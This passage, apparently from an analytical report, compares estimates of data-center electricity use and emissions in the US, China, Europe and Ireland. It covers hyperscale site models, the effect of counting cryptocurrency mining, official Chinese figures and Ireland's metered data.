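The researchers also estimated which fuels generated the data centers' electricity and how much carbon dioxide this emitted. They matched each data center to its balancing authority, the organization that balances electricity supply and demand in that part of the grid. They then assumed that the area's power plants supplied the data center in proportion to how much each plant generated, so they counted a coal plant that produced 10% of the area's electricity as supplying 10% of the data center's.

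On this basis, fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity (38% from natural gas and 15% from coal). The preprint gives 21% for nuclear power and 25% for renewables. Emissions for the year were 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 21 to 31 million), which Dominici compares to Denmark's emissions. The last peer-reviewed estimate for hyperscale sites, based on 2018 data, was 10.5 million tonnes.

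These emissions depend heavily on location. A kilowatt-hour in Wyoming accounted for more than twice as much carbon as one in Oregon. But the method only allocates electricity that plants already generated, so it can't show which plants would have generated less without the data centers. Those plants might be dirtier or cleaner than the local average.

The emissions figure changed far more than the electricity figure across the paper's versions. It fell from more than 52 million tonnes in the February draft to 45 million in the central scenario of the June preprint and 25.7 million in the published paper. Between June and November the electricity use and the fossil share stayed the same, so the drop must come from a lower estimate of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A rough calculation supports the published figure. Gas plants typically emit about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and coal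 plants about 1 kilogram, so the study's mix of fuels would emit about 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, or 25 million tonnes for 82 TWh. The preprint's average of 0.545 kilograms seems too high for a supply that is only 15% coal.

The preprint's comparison with the rest of the grid also changed. In June the preprint put about 90% of the sites' demand in areas with dirtier electricity than the national average. Dominici now puts that share at about a quarter. News stories and policy papers that rely on the preprint for emissions figures are therefore badly out of date, although its electricity estimates still stand.

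### Why 82 TWh does not contradict the larger totals

The 82 TWh figure covers only 403 of the thousands of data centers in the US. It leaves out cryptocurrency mining, nearly all enterprise data centers and most colocation sites. An earlier Harvard-led paper, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), found that 2,132 US data centers used more than 4% of the country's electricity from September 2023 to August 2024. That is at least 160 TWh, about double the hyperscale figure and close to Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023.

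The list doesn't include every hyperscale site either. Using the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, the study estimates that American hyperscale sites used about 120 TWh in 2024. Its 403 sites account for 56% to 82% of that, depending on the load factor. The estimate is based on a total of roughly 200 TWh for all American data centers, but the IEA's latest table gives 183 TWh for 2024. If hyperscale sites have the same 60% share of the lower total, they used about 110 TWh, and the study covers 62% to 90% of that. Neither range is exact, since the study includes some colocation buildings that the IEA may count separately.

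The study also covers an earlier period than figures for 2025 do. Its twelve months ended in April 2025, so eight of them fall in 2024, and the industry was growing by more than a fifth a year. Edwards quotes Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, as saying that the 2026 figures could be substantially larger.

### Asking the operators

Meter readings would be better than any of these models, but nobody has compiled them for the whole country. The US has no federal registration requirement for data centers, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers*, and some owners hide their locations for security or competitive reasons.

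Even the number of sites is uncertain. Data Center Map, an industry directory that relies partly on voluntary submissions, listed more than 4,000 in October 2025, including planned ones. In the earlier Harvard-led paper, 2,132 sites made up 78% of the national total, which implies a total of about 2,700. Much of the gap may come from differences in date and in the treatment of planned sites, but there is no official register to check against. According to Pew Research Center, states including California, Illinois, Minnesota, New Jersey and Virginia have considered bills on data centers' energy sources and on reporting their electricity and water use.

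The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, provides a reliable total for national electricity use. Americans used a record 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to EIA figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* (2026). The agency attributes much of the growth it expects in 2026 and 2027 to data centers, and it expects commercial customers to add demand faster than households. But the commercial sector also includes shops, offices and hospitals, so its growth gives only a loose upper limit on how much demand data centers could have added.

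Some companies publish their own electricity use. The IEA compiled figures for Amazon's cloud business, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and found that their data centers used a combined 110 TWh worldwide in 2024, 20% more than the year before. For Amazon, the agency had to derive electricity use from water data, probably by dividing the company's total water use by the liters it uses per kilowatt-hour.

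Those four companies accounted for about 26% of the IEA's world total for 2024 and about two-thirds of its figure for hyperscale sites. Even if all four fully disclosed their electricity use, most of the industry's use would still have to be estimated. Their figures are worldwide, so they don't give a US total, but they do offer a rough check on the Harvard-led study. If the four companies used 110 TWh worldwide, the study's figure of 82 TWh for 403 US sites, some of which belong to other firms, is plausible.

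Company reports are more useful for tracking growth. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, the largest annual increase in its history, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper. The IEA estimates that total hyperscale use grew about 20% that year. One company's growth can't show the IEA's estimate is too low, but similar figures from the other three would be a reason to revise it.

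### Comparing the estimates

The table lists the main estimates for the US in order of the period they cover. It includes another estimate based on a list of sites. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, from the German research institute Öko-Institut, used data on about 6,700 data centers worldwide from the energy research firm BloombergNEF and put American use at 247 TWh out of a world total of 485 TWh.

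| Source | Period | Scope | Method | US use (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, earlier report | 2023 | All types, no mining | Equipment shipments | 176 |
| IEA | 2024 | Hyperscale, colocation and enterprise | Equipment shipments | 183 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | All types, no mining | Equipment shipments | 192 |
| Statistical Review | 2024 | All main types, with mining | Site list and computing power in use | 249 |
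| Harvard-led study | May 2024 to April 2025 | 403 hyperscale sites, no mining | Site list and load factors | 82 (68 to 99) |
| IEA | 2025 | Hyperscale, colocation and enterprise | Equipment shipments | 224 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025, partly forecast | All types, no mining | Equipment shipments | 234 |
| Öko-Institut | 2025 | Sites in BloombergNEF's data | Site list | 247 |
| Statistical Review | 2025 | All main types, with mining | Site list and computing power in use | 313 |
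| S&P Global, base forecast | 2025 | American data centers | Forecast | 366 |

The International Data Center Authority's figure of 256 TWh would fall between the Öko-Institut's and the Review's. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 5.3% of the EIA's total for US electricity use that year, Berkeley Lab's is 5.6% and the Review's is 7.5%.

Differences in scope and year explain most of the 231 TWh gap between the Harvard-led study and the Review. Adding the rest of the industry in 2024 raises the total from 82 TWh to 183 TWh using the IEA's estimate, or 192 TWh using Berkeley Lab's. Growth in 2025 adds another 41 or 42 TWh. Together, these account for 142 to 152 TWh, a little under two-thirds of the gap.

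The remaining 79 to 89 TWh is a difference between estimates for the same country and year. Part of it arises because the Review includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab excludes. The rest must come from different equipment counts or different assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used.

The IEA estimates that American data centers had 52 GW of capacity in 2025 and used about half of it on average. S&P Global puts capacity at 64.4 GW at the end of the year, and the Review's total implies a load factor of about 55% at that capacity. At the IEA's load factor of 50%, 64.4 GW would use about 280 TWh, so the larger capacity seems to account for more than half of the gap between 224 and 313 TWh, and the higher load factor for the rest.

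Empty buildings are unlikely to explain the difference between the IEA and S&P Global figures. The IEA counts only the capacity of installed equipment, whereas S&P Global's figure can include power for halls that are not yet full. That extra capacity would make S&P Global's implied load factor lower than the IEA's, but it is higher. Either S&P Global counts heavily used sites that the IEA leaves out, or it assumes that the same equipment runs at a higher load.

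## What is counted, and what cryptocurrency mining adds

For 2025, the Energy Institute's world total is 788 TWh and the IEA's is 485 TWh. The 303 TWh gap is almost as large as the Review's figure for the United States. The two organizations use different methods and count different things, and the largest difference in what they count is cryptocurrency mining.

Our World in Data says that S&P Global's figures include cryptocurrency mining and the IEA's do not. It estimates that mining uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, which would explain "almost two-thirds" of the 303 TWh gap between them. That fraction is right only at the top of the range, where mining accounts for 66% of the gap; at the bottom, it accounts for about half. Our World in Data attributes the remaining 103 to 153 TWh to the difference in method.

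The growth of the gap between the two series also suggests that mining explains only part of it. The gap was 141 TWh in 2020 and has since grown by 162 TWh. Mining could explain all of that growth only if it had used almost no electricity in 2020, when Bitcoin was already a large industry.

### What mining is and why it uses so much power

A cryptocurrency is a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of payments instead of relying on a bank. Bitcoin makes up about 60% of the market by value. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes how computers compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, to Bitcoin's record. Each computer picks a number, combines it with the block's data and runs the result through a formula that produces a string of characters. If the string starts with enough zeros, the computer wins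 and its owner receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. No faster method than guessing is known, so specialized machines make trillions of guesses a second.

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining so that a block takes about ten minutes to find, no matter how many machines are running. Adding machines therefore increases electricity use without producing more bitcoins.

A mining machine earns money only while it is guessing, so its owner has a reason to run it day and night unless electricity is too expensive. At the March 2026 price of about $71,000 per bitcoin, a year's new coins would bring in about $11.7 billion. If the machines use 190 TWh a year, they earn roughly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, which has to cover both the electricity and the machines. Miners therefore look for very cheap power and switch off when prices spike, and some in Texas also receive payments for offering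 to do so. The EIA assumes that mines use 80% of their capacity on average, well above the IEA's figure of about half for American data centers.

Most cryptocurrencies need far less electricity than Bitcoin. In 2022 Ethereum, then the second largest, replaced the guessing contest with a system that picks participants by how much of the currency they have put at stake. Its developers expected this to cut its electricity use by 99.5%, and some outside analyses support that. Estimates for Bitcoin alone therefore probably cover most of the electricity used in mining.

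### Whether a mine is a data center

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers with cooling equipment and a large grid connection, so it fits the usual definition of a data center. A utility has to supply a 100-megawatt mine much as it supplies a 100-megawatt cloud campus. Some mines are also becoming ordinary data centers. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports that about 10% of the mining companies in a recent Cambridge survey had devoted some of their power to AI or similar computing, and more than 40% of the others were definitely looking into it.

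Cryptocurrency mining machines do only one kind of calculation and can't store files, run websites or train AI models. They can operate in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions that would be unacceptable to a bank. Converting a mine for AI usually requires better cooling and networking, and costs a lot.

Whether to count cryptocurrency mines depends on the question. Someone planning a power grid should include them, because they need supply like any other large customer, but someone asking how much electricity goes into online services or AI should leave them out. The title of the Review's table, "Data centre power demand", would lead most readers to expect figures that exclude mining.

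### How much mining uses, and where

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) attributes the wide variation in estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use to a lack of primary data. Researchers usually start from the hashrate, the number of guesses that all the machines together make per second. They multiply it by the electricity each guess takes, then add an allowance for cooling.

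Mining's electricity use can be roughly estimated from the hashrate, which was about 1,030 quintillion guesses per second in late 2025. One efficient machine in the Congressional Research Service's report makes 255 trillion guesses per second and draws 5,304 watts. Reaching the full hashrate would take about four million of these machines, which would draw 21.4 GW, or 187 TWh over a year, before cooling. Miners actually use many different models, and an old one in the same report uses nearly five times as much electricity per guess.

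TheEnergyMag reports Cambridge's preliminary estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use as about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, up from 138 TWh in June 2024. Both figures are annual rates at a single point in time. If consumption rose steadily between those dates, Bitcoin used about 173 TWh in 2025, near the middle of Our World in Data's range.

The location of the machines is harder to establish. Three sources give quite different answers for the US share:

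- **About 38%.** Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* gives the US 37.8% of the world's hashrate in the last quarter of 2025, followed by Russia with 15.5% and China with 14.1%. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) has the US at 37.4% in the second quarter of 2026.
- **About half.** The EIA identified 137 American mines and found the maximum power of 101 of them, 10.3 GW in total. At 80% of capacity, it estimated that they used 70 TWh in 2023. That is 51% of Cambridge's world figure for June 2024.
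- **About 75%.** Companies in Cambridge's 2024 survey reported that 75.4% of their electricity use was in the US.

The 75% US share is almost certainly too high. University of Cambridge researchers had data from companies with 48% of the world's mining activity, and American firms were especially willing to take part. A 75% share of 173 TWh would put US mining at 130 TWh, above the US Department of Energy's range of 25 to 100 TWh for 2024.

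The survey is more useful as a minimum. If the surveyed companies did 48% of the world's mining and used 75.4% of their power in the US, American mines used about 36% of the power used for mining worldwide, even if no other company mined there. The 38% figure therefore looks a little low for 2024, though mining has since grown in other countries, such as Ethiopia.

Cambridge's map of mining locations is too old to establish the current US share. The latest version runs to January 2022, when the US share was 37.84%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The close match with Hashrate Index's 37.8% is partly coincidence, because Russia's share more than tripled between the two dates. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that its estimates combine data from mining pools (groups of miners who share rewards), machine sales and software use. These estimates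 measure hashrate, the rate at which machines make guesses, rather than electricity use. If American miners have newer, more efficient machines than average, their share of the electricity is lower than their share of the hashrate.

### How much mining is in the Review's figures

Subtracting all 173 TWh of mining from the Review's world total would remove too much. The table has no row for Russia, so it can't include the roughly 27 TWh that Russian mines used. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 and mining there went underground, so a commercial database probably lists few Chinese mines, which used about 24 TWh. Without Russia, the Review's total includes at most 146 TWh of mining, or 48% of the gap with the IEA. Excluding China as well lowers the maximum to 122 TWh, or 40%. In both cases, mining explains less than half of the gap rather than two-thirds.

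There is good evidence that the US figure includes cryptocurrency mines. S&P Global says that its estimate of 64.4 GW of US capacity includes them. Subtracting the EIA's estimates for mining, 10.3 GW and 70 TWh, leaves 54.1 GW and 243 TWh, which implies a load factor of 51%. This is close to the IEA's estimate of 52 GW running at about half of capacity. Heavy use of the mines would therefore explain why S&P Global's load factor is higher. The comparison is approximate because the EIA's numbers are for 2023 and S&P Global's capacity figure leaves out most enterprise data centers.

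However, S&P Global may have removed cryptocurrency mines from its North American figures before supplying them to the Energy Institute. The Review's North American total is 67 TWh below the forecast that Grama reported, and this difference is about as much electricity as American mines use.

The unexplained fall in the figure for Canada and Mexico also suggests that the Review leaves out some mining. The mining companies in Cambridge's survey used 7.1% of their power in Canada, or about 4.7 TWh. If the Review's 5.5 TWh for the two countries in 2024 included all of that, less than 1 TWh would be left for all other data centers there, which is far too little. At least some Canadian mines must be missing, and some American ones may be too. Our World in Data's statement that mining is included is still the best direct evidence for the table as a whole, but the Energy Institute's notes don't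 confirm it.

### The US share without mining

Removing mining from the total lowers the US share only if the US share of that mining is higher than its share of data center electricity overall. The US accounts for 38% of the mining and 39.7% of the electricity, which are almost equal, so the effect is small. The table uses 173 TWh for mining worldwide, and each row removes only the mining that the Review included under that row's assumption.

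| Assumption | US (TWh) | World (TWh) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, nothing removed | 313 | 788 | 39.7% |
| 38% of mining is in the US | 247 | 615 | 40.2% |
| 38% in the US, Russian mines never included | 247 | 642 | 38.5% |
| 38% in the US, Russian and Chinese mines never included | 247 | 666 | 37.1% |
| Half of mining is in the US | 226 | 615 | 36.8% |
| 75% of mining is in the US | 182 | 615 | 29.6% |
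| American, Russian and Chinese mines never included | 313 | 731 | 42.7% |

The "nearly 40%" estimate still holds. Excluding the 75% row, the results range from about 37% to 43%. Combining the less favorable assumptions (half of mining is in the US, and the original total included no Russian or Chinese mines) gives about 34%. The best single estimate is probably 37% or 38%, because the US figure seems to include many mines and the world total can't include Russian ones.

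After mining is removed, most of the unexplained gap between the Review and the IEA is outside the US. With 38% of mining in the US, the Review's American figure falls to 247 TWh, 23 TWh above the IEA's 224 TWh. For the rest of the world, the Review's figure is higher by 133 to 158 TWh, depending on whether its total includes Chinese mines. The larger gap outside the US is why the IEA's American share is 46% even though its American total is lower.

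### Server rooms, networks, on-site power and devices

The Review leaves out office server rooms and "micro" data centers, so its world total is too low. Its US share is probably slightly too high, because American companies have moved a lot of their computing into large cloud sites. If the missing rooms used 50 TWh worldwide, with 30% of it in the US, including them would lower the US share from 39.7% to 39.1%. The omission also makes it harder to explain why the IEA's total is lower than the Review's. The IEA's total may include these small rooms, because a method based on server shipments can count a server wherever it ends up.

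Including telephone and internet networks would change the US share much more. These are the cell towers, cables and switching equipment that carry data between users and data centers. The IEA estimated that networks used 260 to 360 TWh in 2022, compared with 240 to 340 TWh for data centers, according to EPRINC (2024), an energy research group. Neither the Review nor the IEA includes networks in its data center total for 2025. Every country needs networks roughly in line with its population and wealth, so the US has a much smaller share of them than of data centers. If networks used 310 TWh and 15% of that was in the US, about its share of the world's electricity generation, the US share of the combined total would be 33%. Calling the 40% the US share of "the internet's electricity" therefore overstates that share.

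The US total and share would both be too low if the Review left out electricity that data centers generate on site. S&P Global's 64.4 GW includes only power from the grid. The Review's TWh figures start from the power that computers use, so they should include electricity from any source, but this isn't explicit in the notes. In New York, 11 mining operators had a combined demand of about 7.7 TWh and generated 1.6 TWh of it themselves, according to a draft state report cited by the Congressional Research Service. Each gigawatt of missing on-site power in the US, running at 70% of capacity, would add about 6 TWh to the total and about half a percentage point to the share.

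Neither total includes the laptops, phones and televisions on which people use online services. Including them would raise the world total and almost certainly lower the US share, since most of the world's devices are in other countries. Leaving them out makes sense, though, because there is no clear way to decide how much of their electricity use to count. A laptop, for example, uses electricity whether its owner is asking a chatbot a question or writing a letter offline.

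### All computing, not only AI

The Review's 788 TWh and the 40% US share cover all kinds of computing, including email, video, banking, maps and company records as well as AI. Calling the total "AI's electricity use" is therefore a large mistake. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025 and all others used 330 TWh. The AI-focused sites thus used 32% of the IEA's total, and their 155 TWh equals only 20% of the Review's.

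The line between the two groups is blurry, as Our World in Data acknowledges. The IEA separates them by type of building, so a storage system in an AI-focused site counts as AI, but an AI model running in an ordinary cloud data center doesn't. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* also separates accelerated servers, which contain graphics chips or similar processors, from conventional ones. This doesn't isolate AI perfectly either, since scientists and film studios also use graphics chips.

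Gartner (2025) estimated that AI-optimized servers would use 93 TWh in 2025 out of a total of 448 TWh, or 21%. The IEA's world total differs from Gartner's by only 8%, but its AI figure is two-thirds higher. Cooling may explain some of that gap if Gartner counted only the servers. Multiplying 93 TWh by a PUE of 1.30, the IEA's average for the US, gives 121 TWh. The rest could come from ordinary equipment inside AI-focused sites or from different server counts. These estimates suggest that AI used between a fifth and a third of data center electricity in 2025, excluding mining.

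The evidence for the US alone is weaker. The IEA's country data cover general-purpose and AI servers together, and Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) notes that they don't allow a separate estimate for AI. Our World in Data's July article still suggests that AI-focused sites probably use around 2% of American electricity, compared with 5% for all data centers. If "around 2%" means 1.5% to 2.5%, these sites use 63 to 105 TWh, based on the EIA's total for national consumption. The top of that range is about a third of the 313 TWh in the Review.

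## Whether the US lead holds against China and Europe

Every worldwide estimate that covers both countries puts the US first and China second, but the size of the US lead varies widely. In the Review, US data centers use about 1.5 times as much electricity as China's (313 TWh against 206). The International Data Center Authority estimates 256 TWh for the US and, according to Storrow, only 74.4 TWh for China, which makes the US figure 3.4 times as large.

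The disagreement is mostly about China, where the Review's figure is 2.8 times the Authority's. Their American figures are much closer.

The IEA's estimates fall in between. In April 2025, the agency put China's share of the world's data center electricity use at 25% for 2024, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025), published by Carbon Brief. The agency's world total for 2024 was then 415 TWh, which puts China at about 104 TWh. If China kept its 25% share of the IEA's newer total of 485 TWh for 2025, it used about 121 TWh, and the US used 1.8 times as much.

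The ranking doesn't depend on that assumption. By the IEA's count, all countries other than the US used a total of 261 TWh in 2025. To match the US, China would have to have used 224 TWh of that, leaving 37 TWh for the rest. In the Review's table, Europe alone used about four times that remainder.

### What Chinese agencies report

China's National Energy Administration announced in May 2026 that the country's computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national electricity consumption. The overseas edition of the People's Daily reported the figure (Liao 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*). It also appears in the administration's first annual report on AI and energy, according to the newspaper's main edition (Wang Yunshan 2026, *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*). "Computing center" is the usual official term in China and includes ordinary data centers, AI clusters and supercomputers. The figure almost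 certainly leaves out China's underground cryptocurrency mines.

Neither article explains how the administration arrived at 170 TWh. It may have used billing records from the state grid companies, which would make the figure better than any foreign estimate, or it may have used a model.

An older Chinese estimate reveals more of its method. CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024), a report on "green computing" from a research academy under the industry ministry, put consumption in 2023 at 150 TWh, also 1.6% of the national total. The academy calculated this for the 8.1 million "standard racks" in use at the end of that year and gave an average PUE of 1.48. A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so a single 10-kilowatt rack counts as four. The load factor behind the estimate follows from these numbers:

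1. 8.1 million racks × 2.5 kilowatts = 20.3 GW of computing equipment.
2. 20.3 GW × 1.48 = 30.0 GW for whole facilities.
3. 30.0 GW × 8.76 = 263 TWh a year at full load.
4. 150 TWh ÷ 263 TWh = 57%.

S&P Global's 34.0 GW of Chinese capacity and the Review's 206 TWh imply a load factor of 69%, well above the American 57%. Replacing the 206 TWh with the energy administration's 170 TWh lowers the Chinese load factor to 57% too. The exact match is partly luck, since the capacity figure is for March 2026 and the electricity figures are for 2025. Still, a much higher load factor in China would be a little odd. *算电协同*, a study by the Chinese rating agency Dagong Credit, describes low utilization as a long-standing problem at the country's computing centers, with shortages in some periods and idle equipment in others. The simplest explanation for most of the 36 TWh gap between the Review and the official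 figure is that S&P Global overestimates how busy Chinese sites are.

Overhead doesn't explain the gap, because CAICT's average PUE for China is close to Berkeley Lab's 1.45 for the US. Regional averages in China ranged from 1.39 in the north, where operators can cool with outside air for much of the year, to 1.54 in central China.

### Reasons to doubt the 170 TWh

The official figure is also questionable because it implies growth of only 13% in two years, from 150 TWh in 2023 to 170 TWh in 2025. The Review puts the increase in Chinese consumption over the same period at 56%. Other official Chinese figures also point to fast growth. Consumption at the eight national computing hubs grew by an average of about 39.5% a year over the past three years, according to Liao, and Wang Yunshan gives 66.5% for the hub in Inner Mongolia.

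At 39.5% a year, the hubs' consumption would have nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. If the national total rose by only 20 TWh and consumption outside the hubs stayed flat, the hubs would have used about 21 TWh in 2023, or 14% of the total. That seems low for a group that includes clusters near Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. More likely, CAICT and the energy administration counted different sets of sites, and national consumption grew by more than 20 TWh. In that case, either the 2023 figure of 150 TWh was too high or the 2025 figure of 170 TWh is too low.

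The energy administration also publishes monthly figures for "internet data services", which imply that the category used something like 78 TWh in 2025, less than half of the 170 TWh for all computing centers. SMM's *China's charging services power consumption jumps 56.9%* (2026), a note from a metals-market data firm, reports 49.4 TWh for the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier, which implies 34.3 TWh for the first half of 2025. China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) reports 9.9 TWh for July, up 40.1%, and Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports 9.9 TWh for October, up 34.7%. Those growth rates imply a little over 7 TWh a month in the second half of 2025.

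The two official numbers can both be right. Electricity statistics usually sort customers by industry, so "internet data services" probably covers companies whose main business is running data centers for others. A data center owned by a bank, a ministry or a telephone company would then fall under finance, government or telecommunications. Treating the monthly series as the total for all Chinese data centers misses more than half of their electricity use.

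The Authority's 74.4 TWh is close to the 78 TWh. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* lists governments among the Authority's sources, so the Authority may have used the narrow category, or something like it, as the total. This is a guess, and the closeness could be a coincidence. Either way, 74.4 TWh is less than half of what the Chinese government reports, and the government has no obvious reason to more than double the number.

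Incomplete lists of sites are another possible cause of low foreign estimates. Yuan reports 449 data centers in China at the end of 2023. If those sites held all of CAICT's 8.1 million racks, they would average 18,000 racks each, or 45 megawatts of computing equipment before cooling. That is more than the 39.9-megawatt average of the American hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led study. The average Chinese data center is surely not that big, so the list must be missing many smaller ones.

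On this evidence, China's data centers used between 170 and 206 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the lower end is somewhat more likely if "data center" has its ordinary meaning.

### Europe as a region

Europe is sometimes ranked as a single region alongside the US and China. The Review puts its data center electricity use at 145 TWh in 2025, less than half of the American total. Germany uses the most of any European country in the Authority's figures, with an average draw of 5.5 GW, or about 48 TWh a year. That is less than a fifth of the American figure from the same source.

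If Europe is treated as one unit, it is unclear whether Europe or China ranks second. In the Review's table, Europe used slightly more than China in 2021 (99.5 TWh against 94.4). The two were level in 2022, and China moved ahead in 2023. Europe is probably still ahead in the Authority's figures, because Germany (5.5 GW) and the United Kingdom (2 GW) together nearly match China's 8.5 GW, and other European countries would add to that total.

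The European Union has tried harder than any other large economy to replace estimates with reports from operators. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. The European Commission collects the reports in a central database and publishes combined results on a public dashboard. Under the Commission's 2024 regulation on the database, the data should support "transparent and evidence-based planning and decision making".

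The results so far are mostly ratios. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* summarizes the first round, which gave figures for PUE, water use per kilowatt-hour and the share of renewable energy. Water use varied widely between sites. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data to submit.

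Missing reports distort a total more than an average. If only half of a country's data centers report, their average PUE may still be close to the true one, provided the rest are similar. But their total electricity use will be far too low, and nobody can correct it without knowing how much the rest use. The first round of reporting therefore gives a fair idea of how efficient European data centers are, but a poor estimate of their total electricity use.

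The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a March draft of a rating scheme for data centers, begins by stating that data centers in the EU consumed "[x] TWh" in 2023. It has similar blanks for the expected growth by 2030. Officials may have planned to fill them in later, so the blanks don't prove that no estimate existed. But the Commission had published its analysis of the first reporting round eight months earlier, and the reports had evidently not given it a total to use.

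### Ireland's meters

Ireland has the best national data in Europe because its figures are based on electricity meter readings. In July 2026, the Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that data centers there used 7,663 gigawatt-hours (7.7 TWh) in 2025. This was 23% of all metered electricity in the country, up from 5% in 2015.

The electricity data don't label which customers are data centers, so the CSO has to identify them. It searches the customer records for the names of known operators, consults industry reports and the internet, and checks what business each of the largest users is in. The remaining uncertainty is about which customers belong on the list. The list leaves out small server rooms inside offices, and electricity that a site generates for itself may not pass through the meter. But for the customers on the list, the CSO doesn't have to assume a load factor, a PUE or the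 power draw of an idle server.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers (TWh) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| All other customers (TWh) | 23.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| Data centers' share | 5% | 9% | 14% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

Data centers accounted for 77% of the growth in Irish electricity use between 2015 and 2025. Their consumption grew 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and about 10% in each of the last two years. They now use more electricity than all urban households in Ireland, which account for 18% of consumption.

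In the quarterly figures, household use peaks in winter, while data center use is steadier and rises gradually through the year. The CSO notes a slowdown in the first quarter of both 2024 and 2025, but this is mostly because the first quarter has fewer days. Data centers used 1,830 gigawatt-hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 1,821 in the first quarter of 2025, which was two days shorter. Their daily use rose from 19.9 to 20.2 gigawatt-hours.

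The metered data also provide a check on the Authority's worldwide estimate, which is far too low for Ireland. Computer Weekly reports that the Authority puts data centers at 8.2% of Irish electricity, little more than a third of the measured share, which was last at that level in 2018. The same article gives two shares for Germany (9.5% and 6.1%) and two for the United Kingdom (5.8% and 3.6%) but does not explain the difference. The IET, a British engineering institution, repeated the higher British figure as "roughly 6%".

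The Authority's US figure of 256 TWh is well within the range of the other estimates, and one bad number for a small country doesn't show that it is wrong. But that bad number does make the Authority's very low figure for China harder to trust, because the China figure is also far below one from a national source.

### Three ways to rank the same countries

A country's total data center electricity use is a poor measure of the strain on its grid. The table compares the US, China and Ireland by total use, share of national consumption and use per person. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest estimate for the whole industry in 2025, so the low end for China is the Authority's figure.

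| | United States | China | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center use (TWh) | 224 to 313 | 74 to 206 | 7.7 |
| National consumption (TWh) | 4,195 | 10,368 | 33.0 |
| Share of national consumption | 5.3% to 7.5% | 0.7% to 2.0% | 23% |
| Population (millions) | 342 | 1,405 | 5.5 |
| Use per person (kWh) | 655 to 914 | 53 to 146 | about 1,400 |

The energy administration's figure of 170 TWh for data centers is 1.6% of China's electricity use, or 121 kilowatt-hours per person. The national electricity total comes from China Information News (2026), which noted that no other country had ever passed 10,000 TWh in a year. The population figure comes from Wang Pingping (2026), an official at the National Bureau of Statistics.

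The US is first by total use, and its data centers use 29 to 41 times as much electricity as Ireland's. But data centers take three to four times as large a share of national electricity consumption in Ireland as in the US, and a far smaller share in China than in either. If data centers took the same share of electricity in China as the Review's figures give for the US, they would use about 770 TWh, nearly as much as the Review's total for data centers worldwide.

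This difference in scale affects how hard it is to supply new data centers. China's electricity consumption grew by 5% in 2025, or roughly 490 TWh, more than twice the highest estimate of its data centers' total use. In Ireland, total metered consumption grew by only 1.1 TWh, and data centers accounted for 64% of that growth. A single large campus whose consumption would be negligible in China's national total can require a new power station or transmission line in Ireland.

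The Authority found that public opposition rises noticeably once data centers use more than about 5% of a country's electricity, and it calls 6.25% an effective cap for developed countries. The US is close to that cap by most estimates. Ireland passed it years ago and is now at nearly four times that level, with data center use still growing by 10% a year. The Authority's ranking puts Ireland at only 8.2%, but the metered figure would move it above Singapore (19.5%) to the top. Opposition may well slow construction, but 6.25% is not an effective cap when Ireland, the best-measured country, exceeds it so easily.

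National shares can also mislead because grids are regional. The US average of 5% to 7% combines states with almost no data centers and states such as Virginia, where they are a major part of demand. Comparing Ireland with Virginia would be fairer in some ways than comparing it with the whole US.

Ireland also ranks first in data center electricity use per person, at one and a half to two times the American level, and the American level is at least four times China's. Use per person is better understood as a measure of the industry's size relative to the population, like steel production per person, than as the amount of computing each resident uses. Many of Ireland's data centers belong to American technology companies and serve customers across Europe, and American data centers serve users all over the world.

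### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the US share of world data center electricity run from 40% to 51%:

| Source | Year | US (TWh) | World (TWh) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Review | 2025 | 313 | 788 | 40% |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 | 593 | 43% |
| IEA | 2025 | 224 | 485 | 46% |
| Öko-Institut | 2025 | 247 | 485 | 51% |
| IEA, older edition | 2024 | 183 | 415 | 44% |

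The Authority's world total here is its 67.7 GW multiplied by 8.76.

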